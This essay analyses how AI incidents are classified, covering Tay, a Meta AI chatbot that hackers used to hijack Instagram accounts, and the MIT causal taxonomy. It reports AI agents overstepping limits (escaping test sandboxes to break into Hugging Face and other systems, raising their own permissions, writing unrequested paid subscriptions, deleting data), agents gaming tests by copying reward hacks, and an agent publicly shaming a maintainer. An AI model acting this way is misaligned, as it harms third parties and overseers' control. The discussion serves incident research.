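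Another method is to look for the safeguard that failed, which makes the Instagram takeovers a malfunction. An AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) also calls them the result of "a malfunction in its security logic". Tay is harder to classify this way because Microsoft seems to have had no safeguard against this particular attack that could have failed. If Microsoft specified only that Tay should learn from its users, Tay met its specification. But Microsoft said in its apology that the tweets did not represent how it had designed Tay, which points to a malfunction. One set of labels in the AI Incident Database lists Tay as a failure of specification, robustness and assurance at once, which leaves the question open.

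The remaining method is to record the attacker's intent and the system's weakness in separate fields.

| Method | Tay | Instagram takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Last deliberate wrongful act | Deliberate misuse | Deliberate misuse |
| Failed safeguard | Malfunction, if the design ruled out such messages | Malfunction |
| Separate fields | Intent: some users wanted offensive posts. Weakness: learned from hostile users | Intent: hackers wanted the accounts. Weakness: no check on the email address |

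Separate fields seem best because they keep information that both other methods lose. A single answer can also be unstable. The AI Incident Database's English page for Tay lists AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional, while the Japanese version, *インシデント 6*, lists a human cause and intentional harm. A machine produced both sets of labels, and each set describes half of what happened.

The method counts each mixed incident under both misuse and malfunction, so the shares add up to more than 100% unless the publisher reports the overlap. It also relies on people to fill in the fields, and Krawczyk and colleagues find that the AI Incident Database's optional fields, which include the attacker's intent, are filled in inconsistently.

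*A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) argues that many weaknesses in AI models are already well known, but that nobody knows whether attackers exploit them in practice. The weakness field would therefore be more useful if it recorded exactly what the attacker exploited, rather than "vulnerable to poisoning", which may be true of many other models.

A company whose safeguard has failed has a reason to call the incident an "attack" rather than an accident. In the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), who heads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, sorts incidents into accidents, misuse and security incidents, in which AI is the target, and puts Tay under security. McGregor observes that companies already work together on security, while product liability makes it politically difficult to collect data on accidents.

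### A burgled house and a defective lock

After a burglary, the police look for the burglar and a security engineer examines the lock, without anyone having to decide which was the real cause. A cheap lock doesn't excuse the burglar, but the engineer still examines it because catching one burglar won't keep out the next.

Product law generally asks whether a lock was as safe as people were entitled to expect, or whether its maker could reasonably have designed a better one. The maker of a defective lock can't easily argue that a burglar was unforeseeable, since locks are meant to keep burglars out. Courts differ over which losses the owner can recover. A finding against the maker does not excuse the burglar, which is a good reason to record intent and weakness in separate fields.

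The comparison with burglary understates how many people a software flaw can affect. A burglar has to visit each house, but a single missing check exposed thousands of Instagram accounts. Householders can also usually choose their own locks. Instagram's users could add two-factor authentication, but they could not inspect the recovery system.

### How strong a safeguard has to be

Developers can fairly say that no safeguard stops everyone. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), Meta warned investors about prompt injection in its January 2026 annual report and said that its protective measures "will not provide absolute security". If every successful attack counted as a malfunction, almost any system open to the public would eventually malfunction, and the word would no longer separate careful developers from careless ones. Some abuse also involves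 no flaw that a developer could repair, a view quoted in the title of *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies on reporting flaws.

Critics reply that these attacks often need very little determination. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) points out that the hackers did almost nothing except ask for access, apart from using software to appear to be in the owner's region. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* sees the case as a warning against handing critical functions to a chatbot at all. After Tay, Microsoft apologised and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. Motherboard found it hard to understand how the company had missed that Twitter is often a hub for abusive language.

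The two sides could agree on a standard that depends on the attacker's effort. Some safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a person with tools. A safe rated for 15 minutes has failed if it opens after two minutes, but not if it opens after an hour.

A chatbot might be rated to refuse 999 of every 1,000 attempted jailbreaks. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries once has a 0.1% chance of success, while someone who tries 1,000 times has a chance of 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. A single success therefore doesn't show that the chatbot fell short of its rating, and an investigator needs to see the failed attempts as well.

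But a developer could reasonably be expected to notice a user who tries 1,000 times. Suppose the specification also requires the system to suspend an account after 20 attempts. An attacker's chance of getting through in 20 attempts is only about 2%. If an attacker succeeds on the 600th attempt, the system has malfunctioned by failing to suspend the account, even if the chatbot refused as often as it should.

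A developer could set itself a very low rating, so investigators should also ask how easily it could have prevented the attack. A general warning to investors is no help with that question, because it would be true whether the safeguards were good or bad.

By this standard, the Instagram takeovers involved a clear malfunction. The hackers made little effort, and the system did not make the elementary check of comparing the new email address with the one on file. Meta said in its letter that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". That may be accurate for the chatbot alone, but the chatbot was part of the recovery system that lacked the check. As with Waymo's cars and the school bus, it makes more sense to judge the whole product than its parts.

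The Tay case is less clear. Filtering everything a chatbot might learn from strangers was harder than checking an address, and Microsoft had evidence from XiaoIce that people would behave. Still, the critics are probably right that a public test on Twitter called for more caution, since the attack worked in less than a day. How far the law requires developers to expect abuse is a separate question.

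### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks drawn from published frameworks, has separate categories for attacks on AI and attacks that use it. Subdomain 2.2 covers weaknesses that people can exploit in AI systems and in the tools and hardware behind them, for example to steal a model. Subdomain 4.2 covers using AI to develop cyber weapons such as computer viruses, to develop or enhance other weapons, or to cause mass harm with weapons.

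Distinguishing attacks on an AI from attacks that use one is useful because the defences differ. A developer can strengthen its own system against theft, but the victims of a virus need protection on their own computers. The distinction gives odd results when the AI is both the target and the tool, as when someone jailbreaks a chatbot and then has it write a virus. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which compares the MIT list with a classification built from Reddit posts, matches its category for prompt injection and jailbreaking to both 2.2 and 4.2 in the MIT list. But *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper behind the list, puts each risk in only the most relevant category, even though it acknowledges that the domains overlap.

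The label can also depend on whether the system had safeguards, which makes no difference to the victim. McGregor argues that misuse becomes a security matter once a system has safeguards, because the hosted model was not supposed to fulfil the request. If two criminals get the same virus from two chatbots, one with safeguards and one without, the first case could be classified as a security incident (2.2) and the second as misuse (4.2). A developer that added safeguards might then see its recorded misuse fall and its security incidents rise, even if criminals got as many viruses as before.

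Allmendinger and colleagues had to assign each of 9,001 incidents to one subdomain, and they put the Instagram takeovers under 2.2. They also wrote rules for close calls, which coders apply in order. Under the first rule, coders consider who drove the harm and assign "a person deliberately using AI to harm" to domain 4. The third rule places attacks on the AI system itself in 2.2. A coder who treated the takeovers as a close call could therefore stop at the first rule and put them under domain 4, probably as fraud against specific victims.

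Two language models coded the incidents, the second coding only a 10% sample. They agreed closely on the type of risk, with a score of 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But both were Claude models, so they may have read an ambiguous rule the same way.

The choice also affects the study's results. Allmendinger and colleagues count 2.2 among "system failures", together with false information and unreliable performance, and find that companies' filings had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of these failures. This figure therefore combines attacks with failures that needed no attacker. Classifying the takeovers under domain 4 would have excluded them from it.

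The AI Incident Database places Tay outside both subdomains, under 1.2, exposure to toxic content. That label describes what Twitter's users saw but not what caused it. The MIT list mixes kinds of harm with ways of causing it, so a poisoned chatbot that posts abuse fits at least two entries.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, puts attacks on AI and harmful uses of it in one category, "Security and Misuse", so auditors don't have to choose between them. It classifies unintentional failures separately because anticipating attackers and controlling quality are different disciplines. But a company would need both disciplines to prevent another case like Meta's, where the attackers got in through an ordinary bug.

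A database could instead record separately whether the AI was the target and whether it was the tool. A stolen model would count only as a target, a cloned voice only as a tool, and Meta's chatbot as both.

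## Harmful actions that AI agents take on their own initiative

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI coding agent to create a demo account with realistic data. The app's free plan was too limited for this, so the agent used stored credentials to write a paid subscription directly into the live database. Nobody had asked it to upgrade the account, and there was no sign of an attacker.

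An own-initiative action is a harmful action that an agent takes in pursuit of a goal, without any user asking for it or any third party inducing it. The goal is often ordinary. In this case it was the demo account, and only the agent's way of pursuing it was a problem.

### Four questions in order

An investigator can isolate these cases by asking four questions and stopping at the first "yes". The last three examples in the table come from Shaffer Shane and colleagues.

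| Question | Kind of harm if "yes" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone instruct the agent to do it? | Deliberate misuse or harm as deployed | Spies set agents to collect material from websites |
| Did a third party induce it? | Mixed incident | A stranger manipulated an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund, and it sent him or her about $270,000 |
| Was it a mistake? | Malfunction | A user told Google's Antigravity coding tool to "clear the cache", and it deleted everything on the D: drive |
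| Was it a means to the task? | Own-initiative action | The paid subscription |

If every answer is "no", the investigator has not yet explained the action and should record the cause as unknown.

Whether an agent was following instructions has to be judged for the particular action it took. Someone who tells an agent to break into a practice computer has not told it to break into a real company. Vague orders are harder to judge. A manager who tells an agent to do whatever it takes has not asked for any specific harm but has arguably accepted the risk of it, so the record should include the exact wording.

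The check for a mistake comes before the check for whether the action was a means to completing the task, because an action can be both. For example, an agent might free up storage by deleting a colleague's only copy of some records. The deletion helps with the task whether or not the agent knew it was the only copy. If the agent mistook the file for a duplicate, the loss is a malfunction. If it checked, found no other copy and deleted the file anyway because it was the largest, the deletion is an action taken on the agent's own initiative.

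### Incidents collected from social media

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from what its developers or users want. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an agent may act against its user's wishes without hiding it.

They searched the social network X for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. The search returned nearly 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts, including any screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour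 was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary one. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and after the team merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

The team instructed the model to "default to mundane error" whenever it was unsure. This rule fits the order of the four questions, and it seems right for posts on a social network, where people are more likely to share a screenshot if it looks sinister. On 52 test posts, the model agreed slightly more closely with the consensus of two human reviewers than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

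Most of the evidence is still fairly weak. About three-quarters of the incidents scored only 5, meaning that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about the report. One incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

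Monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of scheming doesn't fully explain the increase. But more people were using agents by the end, and the study has no figure for how often agents behaved properly, so it can't show that agents had become more inclined to misbehave.

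The 698 incidents also include some actions that agents did not take on their own initiative, such as the cryptocurrency transfer, which a stranger induced, and the deletion of the drive, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute to a misinterpreted instruction.

### Failing to follow instructions or pursuing another goal

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the boundary between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred". When an agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete, the deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent has an objective its user doesn't share, misunderstood the request, or lost track of it.

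More evidence may not settle whether an agent malfunctioned or pursued a goal of its own. Several coding assistants in the study released code to live systems after their users had forbidden it. An assistant that does this fails to follow an instruction, but it also behaves as it would if releasing code were its goal. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that training a model to specialise in coding might give it an implicit goal of this kind.

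Working around a restriction is better evidence that an agent knew about it than simply violating it. OpenAI's Codex, running in a mode that let it read files but not change them, noted the restriction in its written reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. An agent that had overlooked the restriction would have had no reason to raise its permissions. That change is stronger evidence than the note, because written reasoning does not always accurately describe what produced an action.

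The rule of assuming an error will probably need to change because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation as models get better at complex tasks. A database that kept this rule for years could record more and more deliberate-looking workarounds as errors.

### What registries and logs can establish

It is easier to establish from public records whether an attacker was involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 92 of them there was no adversary, and 87 of those caused real harm, nearly half of the registry's 184 records of real harm.

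Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts reflect who publishes and what they choose to disclose, so the figures are not failure rates and do not show that half of all harm from agents happens without an attacker. They also acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents, although a company with that interest would seem to gain more from finding attacks. The more useful finding is that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of safety tests for agents, involve an attacker's instructions, so an agent could pass every one and still do harm when nobody is attacking it.

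The "no adversary" class combines mistakes with actions that AI agents take on their own initiative. For example, the registry includes a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. That brief description could fit either a mistake or an action the agent took on its own initiative. Kumar and colleagues also mark the AI's role in the event as debatable in 113 records.

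An investigator needs to know what the agent saw and did at each step to tell whether it caused harm by mistake or as a means to a goal. Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three types of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task or access to more tools than the task requires. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

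In the demo account case, training that rewarded finished tasks might be a system factor, and the stored credentials were a contextual one. The agent doesn't seem to have misunderstood the request, so its error was probably in deciding what to do, but the drive deletion began with an error in understanding. An investigator can record several causes for one incident. This helps because the developer can retrain the agent while the deployer removes the credentials.

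Ezell and colleagues note that incident databases rarely contain the evidence needed for such an analysis. They want developers to keep complete logs of an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, and to share them with investigators on request. Until that happens, people who classify incidents from news reports will often have to guess whether an action was a mistake.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

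An agent's surroundings can change how often it breaks rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests wrongly rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams with a shared record of each member's work. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated.

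Ordinary error probably does not explain this behaviour, because the agents had to write code that passed a test that correct code would fail. Whether a third party induced it is less clear. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, but cheating also began without a planted example. When the team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. A teammate's example also differs from an attack, since no person is using it to cause harm. It seems best to classify the copied cheat as an action the agent took on its own initiative and record the example as a contextual factor. If an attacker had planted the cheating agent, the case would be a mixed incident.

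Behavior in the experiments also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems and the cheating harmed nobody, so the results are evidence about how rule-breaking spreads, not how much damage it does.

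### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing several models on difficult hacking exercises. The models had fewer safeguards than its released products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, shared discoveries through an improvised message board, and then obtained some private data from Hugging Face.

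This is a fairly clear case of AI agents acting on their own initiative. OpenAI had told the agents to solve the exercises but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, and it describes their actions as ones "that no human directed". When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the break-in, it said the models had been looking for the solutions to the test. Ignorance doesn't explain the attack, since one agent called it "arguably unauthorized" and mentioned the goal as a reason to continue.

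OpenAI identifies four contributing patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. The exercises also played a part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI to form their own view for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

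The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want.

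Anthropic later changed its mind. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, after finding a fourth case, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated. It added that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

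In these cases, it is hard to say whether an action was a mistake. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It was wrong, but the error allowed it to continue. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, piece by piece and without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. An investigator who finds a mistake should therefore check whether the agent still makes it when the task doesn't depend on it. If it doesn't, the mistake is at best a partial explanation for the action.

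The misconfiguration also can't explain all the unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took some in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where it had internet access by design.

The European Commission's response has so far focused on the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was investigating both and that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for information and was still assessing their replies in early December, and that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Act exempts research, but Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.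 On that basis, the Commission could judge the companies' precautions without deciding what the agents were trying to do.

### Can an agent intend?

Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) adapts ideas from criminal law to programs. Roughly, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. Ashton separately defines intent for results that are a means to something else, and "oblique" intent for side effects that the agent foresees as almost certain.

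The agent's aim is the hardest condition to check. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines intention by what the agent would do in other circumstances. Put simply, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in advance would make some other action at least as good for the agent as the one it chose. The practical test is whether the agent would still take the same action if the outcome were already secured.

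Suppose an agent has to finish a report by noon, but a colleague's program is taking up the computer they share. The agent shuts the program down, and the colleague loses a day's work. The agent scores 10 points for finishing the report on time or 4 for finishing it late, and loses 1 point for the extra step of shutting something down.

| Situation | Score if it shuts the program down | Score if it doesn't | What it does |
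|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 9 | 4 | Shuts it down |
| The computer already has room for both | 9 | 10 | Leaves it alone |
| The colleague's work is already lost, but the program is still running | 9 | 4 | Shuts it down |

If the computer already had enough room, the agent would not shut the program down, so it intended to make room. It would still shut the program down if the colleague's work were going to be lost anyway, so it did not intend the loss, which is a side effect it is indifferent to. Its developer could prevent this by deducting 6 points for destroying someone's work. Shutting the program down would then score 3, and the agent would leave it running and accept a late report.

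The test can mislead an investigator who chooses the wrong outcome. Most of OpenAI's agents had already obtained the correct answer to their exercise by cheating, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days afterwards. They had read online that the grader also checked how an agent had found its answer, so they reasoned that they had not yet passed. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. An investigator who treated having the answer as the outcome could wrongly conclude that the agents were no longer after a solution. The outcome to test is therefore a pass as the agent understood it.

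Anthropic has run similar experiments, restarting models partway through the incidents and changing the evidence in front of them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly carried on as the signs of a real target grew clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These experiments changed what the models could know but not what they had already achieved, so they don't directly test intent in Ward and colleagues' sense. A researcher could use the same method to test that by giving the model a passing grade and seeing whether the attack continues.

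Under this definition, saying that an AI agent intended a harm only predicts its behaviour. An investigator can use the definition to predict which changes would stop the agent, and that prediction can be right or wrong whether or not the agent has any experiences. Ezell and colleagues similarly use "cognitive errors" to describe observable flaws without implying a human-like mental state. The word "intended" can still seem to attribute a mind to software, and people who read that an AI "intended" a break-in may imagine malice and may overlook the company that left the AI connected to the internet.

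This reply works for prediction, but passing the test can't be enough for blame. A simple thermostat would arguably pass, since it leaves the heating off if the room is already warm, and nobody would blame a thermostat. Courts may not need the test anyway if they follow Ayres and Balkin and judge the people responsible by objective standards.

### Where to file these cases

One option is to classify these actions as malfunctions. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), does so and attributes the malfunction to misconfigured test environments. This classification keeps attention on the people who built and ran the tests and requires no theory of machine intent.

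But the label again depends on what counts as the specification. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems the models could attack, and if one sentence had ruled out other companies' systems, the same side effect could have been classified as a malfunction. Calling an action a malfunction also wrongly suggests that the fix is to make the agent better at its task. An agent that understood instructions better would not have deleted the D: drive, but one that was better at passing hacking exercises might have entered Hugging Face's systems sooner.

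Another option is to attribute the intent to the AI, which the MIT causal taxonomy allows. This at least records that the action served a goal. However, "intentional" would probably lead readers to think that the agent was aiming for the harm, when in most of these cases it seems to have been pursuing something else. People working from news reports also can't rerun the model to check what it was pursuing. Developers might welcome such an entry because it blames their product rather than them.

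Harmful actions that an agent takes on its own initiative seem to fit best in a separate class. They would still belong in the row for harm that nobody intended, because that row concerns human intent, but their classification would no longer depend on how the developer worded the specification. Each entry should state the goal the action served, whether the agent's instructions prohibited it, and the evidence that it wasn't an ordinary mistake. Separate fields should record failings by the developer and the deployer, such as leaving an internet connection open, so that the agent's initiative doesn't excuse them.

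The drawback is that the boundary with malfunction will stay unclear, and editors who have only a screenshot will often be unsure which category applies. They could follow Shaffer Shane and colleagues in assuming an error, if they mark the entry as provisional. Even with full access to the logs, Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its account of its own models, so editors should expect to revise their entries too.

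## Entity, intent and timing in the MIT causal taxonomy

The MIT causal taxonomy, a widely used part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, classifies each risk by the entity that causes it, whether it is intentional and when it occurs. An entry can therefore record an AI system as causing harm intentionally. The repository also includes a list of domains and subdomains that separates attacks on AI from attacks that use it.

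### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

The scheme began as a table in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The table classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous by their cause and by whether they happen before or after deployment.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer or even a janitor sabotages the software | Hackers reverse the goal of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to cause as many cases as possible |
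| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | People extract a complete AI from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
| Independently | A system that improves itself starts to pursue its own goals | A superhuman system passes every safety test for years while waiting to take over |

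"Independently" means that the danger comes from changes the system makes to itself. Yampolskiy was thinking mainly about very intelligent future systems, which helps explain the alien signal. He also warns that dangerous properties can enter a system at both stages and that most of the problems fit several categories.

Yampolskiy puts harm from AI systems that work as their builders intended in two different categories. He counts military robots as dangerous on purpose. But he also imagines Islamic State correctly building an AI to enforce its religious law, and he discusses this under mistakes in design because people in the West may consider the system malevolent, even though Islamic State would have made no mistake by its own standards.

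### From a table to three fields

Peter Slattery and nine colleagues turned the table into the causal taxonomy while compiling the repository, which they describe in *The AI risk repository*. They searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks and found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices and put the most promising records first. They kept 43 documents, and later recommendations raised the total to 74. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, held about 770 risks. The repository now holds 1,725.

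The team built the taxonomy by coding a sample of risks with an existing scheme, changing whatever didn't work and trying again. They started with Yampolskiy's table because it was simple, comprehensive, often cited and clear about what each category meant. Before coding any risks, they split the table's causes into two fields, one for where a risk comes from and one for intent. At this stage they translated both "independently" cells as unintentional, so none of the eight pathways had an AI causing harm on purpose, although separating the fields had made that combination possible.

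Coders then found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be causes, so the team replaced it with "actor". An expert objected that some AI systems are tools, and that a tool such as a gun is not an actor, so the team changed "actor" to "entity". It also reduced every field to two main values and "other".

Slattery and colleagues have coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way. Most of the rest had too little information to code or were not risks by the team's definition, such as a heading that just named regulation.

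| Field | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

Leaving out "other", the three fields give eight combinations. The shares below come from the repository, but the examples and their placement do not.

| Entity | Intent | Timing | Share | Example |
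|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Intentional | After | 18% | A fraudster clones a relative's voice |
| AI | Unintentional | After | 14% | A driverless car enters a closed lane |
| AI | Intentional | After | 5% | A coding agent gives an account a paid subscription so that it can finish a task |
| Human | Unintentional | After | 4% | Staff paste confidential material into a chatbot |
| Human | Unintentional | Before | 3% | Engineers train a hiring tool on biased records without noticing |
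| Human | Intentional | Before | 2% | A programmer sabotages a system before its release |
| AI | Unintentional | Before | 2% | A model under test deletes its developer's files by mistake |
| AI | Intentional | Before | Under 2% | Agents break into another company's systems during a test |

These eight rows cover only about half of the coded risks. The other half have "other" in at least one field, because the source was vague or the risk fitted more than one value.

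Several of these examples could be classified differently. The definitions list choosing poor training data as a human cause, but an AI system makes the biased decision, so the hiring tool fits both categories. Coders attributed 71% of the risks of unfair discrimination to AI and only 13% to humans. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one entity simplifies risks that arise from people and AI systems together. They also have not tested whether people outside their team would assign the same labels.

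### Expecting a harm and wanting it

Under the taxonomy, a risk is intentional if it occurs due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. The team's earlier definition, that an intentional risk comes from intentional action, was circular. The new definition avoids this, but it depends on what someone expected, which can differ from what they wanted.

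| | Someone expected the harm | Nobody expected the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone wanted it** | A fraudster clones a voice: intentional | A thief tries a trick that hardly ever works on a bank's chatbot, and the chatbot pays out: unintentional |
| **Nobody wanted it** | A warehouse owner sets a pace that is sure to injure workers: intentional | A driverless car enters a closed lane: unintentional |

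Calling the warehouse injuries intentional is defensible, since tort law would treat them in much the same way. But it is plainly wrong to classify the theft as unintentional just because the thief expected to fail.

Few coders would label the theft that way. They would probably rely on the definition's examples, such as an AI "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", which uses "intentionally" in its everyday sense. But this makes the warehouse harder to code, because someone who follows the definition will record the injuries as intentional, while someone who follows the examples may not. A reader of the database can't tell which one the coder followed.

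The definition also doesn't specify whose goal or expectation counts. This matters a great deal when the entity field contains "AI", and less when one person does everything, as in the theft.

### At least 127 intentional harms by AI

The AI Incident Database gives the taxonomy's labels for 988 incidents.

| Field | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Intentional 416, unintentional 560, other 12 |
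| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

These totals show that at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents, or at least 30%, are attributed to AI. Even if every incident with "human" or "other" as its entity were intentional, those would account for only 281 + 8 = 289, leaving 416 − 289 = 127 with "AI" as their entity. Every human-caused incident labelled "unintentional" raises that number by one.

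These seem to be cases of AI systems pursuing their own goals, and the combination is most common in the repository among such risks. It makes up 51% of the risks about AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's and 67% of those about AI having dangerous capabilities, but no more than 7% in almost every other subdomain.

The incident counts rule this out as the main explanation, at least if the domain labels are right. Both subdomains belong to domain 7, where 253 of the 261 incidents are about systems that lacked capability or robustness. That leaves eight for the rest of the domain, so at least 119 of the 127 must be about something other than AI pursuing its own goals or having dangerous capabilities.

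Many of them are probably fakes. A fraudulent video of a celebrity fits both entity definitions, because "AI" includes generating harmful content and "human" includes improper use of an AI system. A coder might enter "AI" because software made the video and "intentional" because a person wanted it. Each answer is reasonable, but together they attribute the intent to the software and leave out the person who had it. Fakes are also common enough to explain the number. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the same taxonomy to the same database, generating deepfake video is the purpose most often assigned to incidents.

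Some of the 127 may involve harm that the deployer intended, such as a face recognition system used to follow people. Others may be labelling mistakes. The totals don't show how many there are of each, so someone would have to read the records to find out.

This affects anyone who uses the labels to count deliberate misuse. Selecting "human" and "intentional" would find at most 281 incidents and miss any fake filed under AI. Selecting "intentional" alone would find all 416, but it would mix fraud with harm as deployed and with actions that agents took on their own. Requiring "intentional" to describe the entity in the same record would help. The fraudulent video would then have to be labelled "human" and "intentional". Whether "intentional" makes sense for an AI agent would remain an open question, but it would be clear which records it affects.

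### Why nearly every incident happens after deployment

The timing field does little to distinguish one incident from another. Two of the 988 incidents picked at random have a 94% chance of sharing a timing label, compared with 50% for intent and 58% for entity. For two of the repository's risks, the chance of sharing a timing label is only 46%.

This is partly because most systems can't hurt the public until the public uses them. But the timing field has also changed meaning. Yampolskiy's table classified systems by when they became dangerous, and a design flaw made a system dangerous before deployment even if it harmed nobody until later. Someone coding an incident is more likely to record when the harm happened.

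A coder who goes by the date of the harm will enter "after deployment" for both Tay and Waymo's cars, even though their faults arose at different times. Tay became abusive only after its release, by learning from the people who talked to it. Waymo's cars were released with software that already handled construction zones badly. More testing before release might have exposed the fault in the cars, but preventing Tay's abuse required someone to monitor what it was learning.

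A field for when the fault arose would separate these cases, and a second field could record the date of the harm. It would still sometimes be unclear whether a fault arose before or after deployment because, as Slattery and colleagues point out, developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update their models continuously. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was new, for example, but ChatGPT had been in use for years.

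Slattery and colleagues interpret deployment as the point at which end users, and not just developers, are using a product. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so "before deployment" seems right for them. The label is informative here because it shows that a company can harm outsiders with a system it has not released.

### Coding a sentence and coding an event

Slattery and colleagues designed the taxonomy for risks described in other people's work, and they coded each risk as the source presented it, without trying to infer what the authors meant. Under their early coding guide, risks from the same hiring tool could therefore be coded differently depending on the wording. If a document warns that someone could deliberately design an AI to be biased against a group, the risk is intentional. If it warns that incomplete data may accidentally make an AI biased,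 the risk is unintentional. If it says only that an AI may be biased, the risk could be either.

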